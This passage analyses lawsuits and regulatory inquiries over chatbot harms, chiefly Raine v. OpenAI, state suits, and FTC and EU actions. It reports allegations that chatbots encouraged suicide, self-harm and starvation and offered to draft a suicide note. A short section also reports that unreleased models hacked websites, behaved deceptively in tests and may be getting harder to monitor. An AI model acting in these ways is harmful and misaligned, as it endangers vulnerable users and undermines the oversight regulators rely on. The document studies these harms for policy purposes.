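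The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly matched thousands of customers to suspected shoplifters. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. FTC settlements often last 20 years and can require regular assessments by outsiders, much like a governance review imposed by the regulator.

### Inquiries into harm to users

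In September 2025 the FTC sent study orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. No report seems to have appeared yet. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and took until September 2024 to publish the results.

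Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI that same month and that eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. It is unclear whether the earlier inquiry led to these lawsuits. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, while the chatbot encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

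To win a deception case, a state has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead people, so an internal test that contradicts an advertisement could be powerful evidence. The state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which avoids the problem that left Tom's case at "possible". However, a company can protect itself by promising less, or by publishing less about the harm it finds, without making its chatbot any safer.

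Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in October its attorney general released passages that the public version of the complaint had blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that one passage describes a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user said a chatbot had mocked them for being mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves. In another passage, a chatbot advised a user who was worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. Kentucky alleges that some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages. Oberoi, a journalist, couldn't reproduce the behaviour in a few attempts, which is weak evidence that the chatbots don't behave this way.

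If the email is genuine, Character.AI had a direct warning seven months before it announced its restriction on minors. The public learned of the warning only because a state sued, and only after a nine-month wait.

Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates Kentucky's case. American bankruptcy law pauses most private lawsuits against a company but generally lets a state keep enforcing its consumer laws, so Kentucky can probably continue, although it can't simply collect any money it wins. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million, and an order against Character.AI might not bind whoever runs the technology next.

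### Inquiries into other safety incidents

The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly concerns incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The agency began it in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands went out on 14 October and run to more than 50 pages each, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. They also cover marketing materials and documents on safeguards and privacy, which could reveal what the companies knew about harm to users. The FTC planned to question executives as well.

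Uuk reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents of this kind had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to follow up by testing the models and, if necessary, imposing fines or taking the models off the market. They point out that the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

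The Commission could use the same powers to ask about suicides and psychosis, because Article 55 also covers serious harm to health. It hasn't announced such a request, perhaps because a break-in is easier to date and trace than psychological harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note.

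They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but the last photograph he uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16.

It is unclear how the Raines obtained these scores. They found the conversations on Adam's devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so their lawyers may have run the saved messages through it themselves. That would fit the *New York Times* report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm that spring. If the lawyers did produce the scores, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but only OpenAI's logs can show what it flagged at the time and whether anyone read the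 flags.

The Raines cite OpenAI's claim that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, by OpenAI's estimate, about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. The rising number of flags is better evidence. A rule that counted each user's flags over time could have detected the increase, even though the last photograph scored zero.

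OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court filing, it attributed any harm to misuse, because its terms forbid users to use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safeguards, and require those under 18 to have a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts long predated his use of it.

The complaint supports the last point, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law the Raines only have to prove that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death, not the sole cause. The misuse defence looks weaker, because manufacturers generally have to guard against foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that an unhappy teenager might confide in a chatbot.

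On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later made more changes, several of which resemble what the family wants the court to order.

| What the Raines want the court to order | What OpenAI has done since |
|---|---|
| Age verification for users | Estimates users' ages and applies different safeguards to teenagers |
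| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Optional parental controls since September 2025 |
| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to parents with linked accounts, if reviewers find a serious concern |
| An automatic end to conversations about suicide methods | Reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Apparently nothing comparable |

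The lawsuit probably hastened these changes, but press coverage and the FTC's study orders added pressure within weeks, so nobody can say how much the lawsuit contributed. OpenAI is also left to judge for itself whether the changes work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after the parental controls appeared. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

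No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and lawyers had told the court in July to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Joint management avoids contradictory rulings and repeated searches of the same internal records, but the Raines, who sued before most of the others, have to wait for cases that arrived later.

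A central question in all of these lawsuits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care (*strict liability*). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove that the company was careless.

### What lawsuits achieve, and how late

A private lawsuit can settle before a jury decides what harmed the user, as happened in the case brought by Sewell Setzer's family. They sued Character.AI and Google eight months after his death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of their claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families presumably received money sooner than they would have through a trial, but other companies and researchers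 can't learn from internal records that the public never saw.

A verdict can set a standard for a whole industry. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. That verdict concerned social media, but the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases also focus more on design, such as memory and flattery, than on single replies.

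Courts can act quickly when the danger is immediate and the remedy is simple. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected one person without changing the chatbot. To order a change for everyone, the court would have to understand the fault and weigh the effects on millions of other users.

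Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of harm, because a family needs a lawyer, a serious injury and usually a transcript to bring one. Someone who spent a year isolated and mildly depressed has little reason to sue, so ongoing conditions like these rarely reach a court unless a state sues over them.

### Whether liability discourages monitoring

The flags are central to the Raines' case that OpenAI knew of the danger. A company without a self-harm filter would have no flags for a plaintiff to find, which could discourage companies from looking for harm.

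Suppose 100 users a year come to serious harm, and each case costs a company $1 million on average. The company starts monitoring and prevents 30 of these cases. In the other 70, its logs are now proof that it knew about the danger, so the cost per case rises to $1.5 million. The total rises from $100 million to $105 million, although fewer people come to harm. Monitoring that prevents a share *d* of cases lowers the company's liability only if the cost per case rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *d*), which is 1.43 here.

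The size of this effect depends on the type of claim. Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which California allows if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. Negligence also covers dangers that a company should have known about, so choosing not to investigate is a poor defence. Strict liability for a defective design doesn't depend on what the company knew.

However, in California, a company's fix can be used against it in a strict-liability claim. State law bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability. The court reasoned that mass manufacturers would improve their products anyway to avoid more injuries and lawsuits. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines may therefore be able to cite the parental controls as evidence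 that a safer design was possible.

OpenAI's behaviour is more consistent with the court's view. It published its first prevalence figures two months after the Raines sued and was searching for discussions of suicide by November 2025. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one company under intense publicity. No published study seems to have measured how liability affects monitoring at chatbot companies.

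Monitoring can also lead to lawsuits. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action because outside contractors read conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. More monitoring also makes it harder for a company to argue that it didn't know about a danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn.

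### A duty of care written into law

A statutory duty of care could apply before anyone is harmed. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but families first have to persuade a court that it applies to a chatbot, and they can usually sue only after an injury. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a duty to protect minors, with published safety tests, that would cover a chatbot's design, development and operation. The group cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, and 24% did so daily. It also argues that the duty has to cover small companies, because teenagers may switch from safer chatbots to less safe ones.

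Companies and their trade associations object that "reasonable" and "foreseeable" are too vague to design a product around. A cautious company might block any teenager who seems sad, or block teenagers altogether. California's governor vetoed a bill restricting companion chatbots for children in October 2025 over a similar concern, warning that it could amount to a total ban. Companies would also have to find out who is a minor, which may mean collecting identity documents from adults.

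In 2024 the trade association NetChoice persuaded a federal appeals court to keep blocking a similar rule in California, which required online companies to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. A duty to publish safety tests could face the same challenge. Its defenders could answer that the tests would examine the company's own product, not what other people post. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, though the judge in the Setzer case declined to treat them as such early in the lawsuit.

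The objection about vagueness is easier to answer, because legislators could require companies, at a minimum, to test for named harms, monitor for them after release, record what happens and reassess the product when a threshold is crossed. If monitoring were required, a company could no longer reduce its liability by not looking for harms. Legislators could also protect some internal safety analyses from use in lawsuits while leaving the conversations and logs available to plaintiffs. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005, when Congress shielded certain patient-safety analyses but not patients' medical records.
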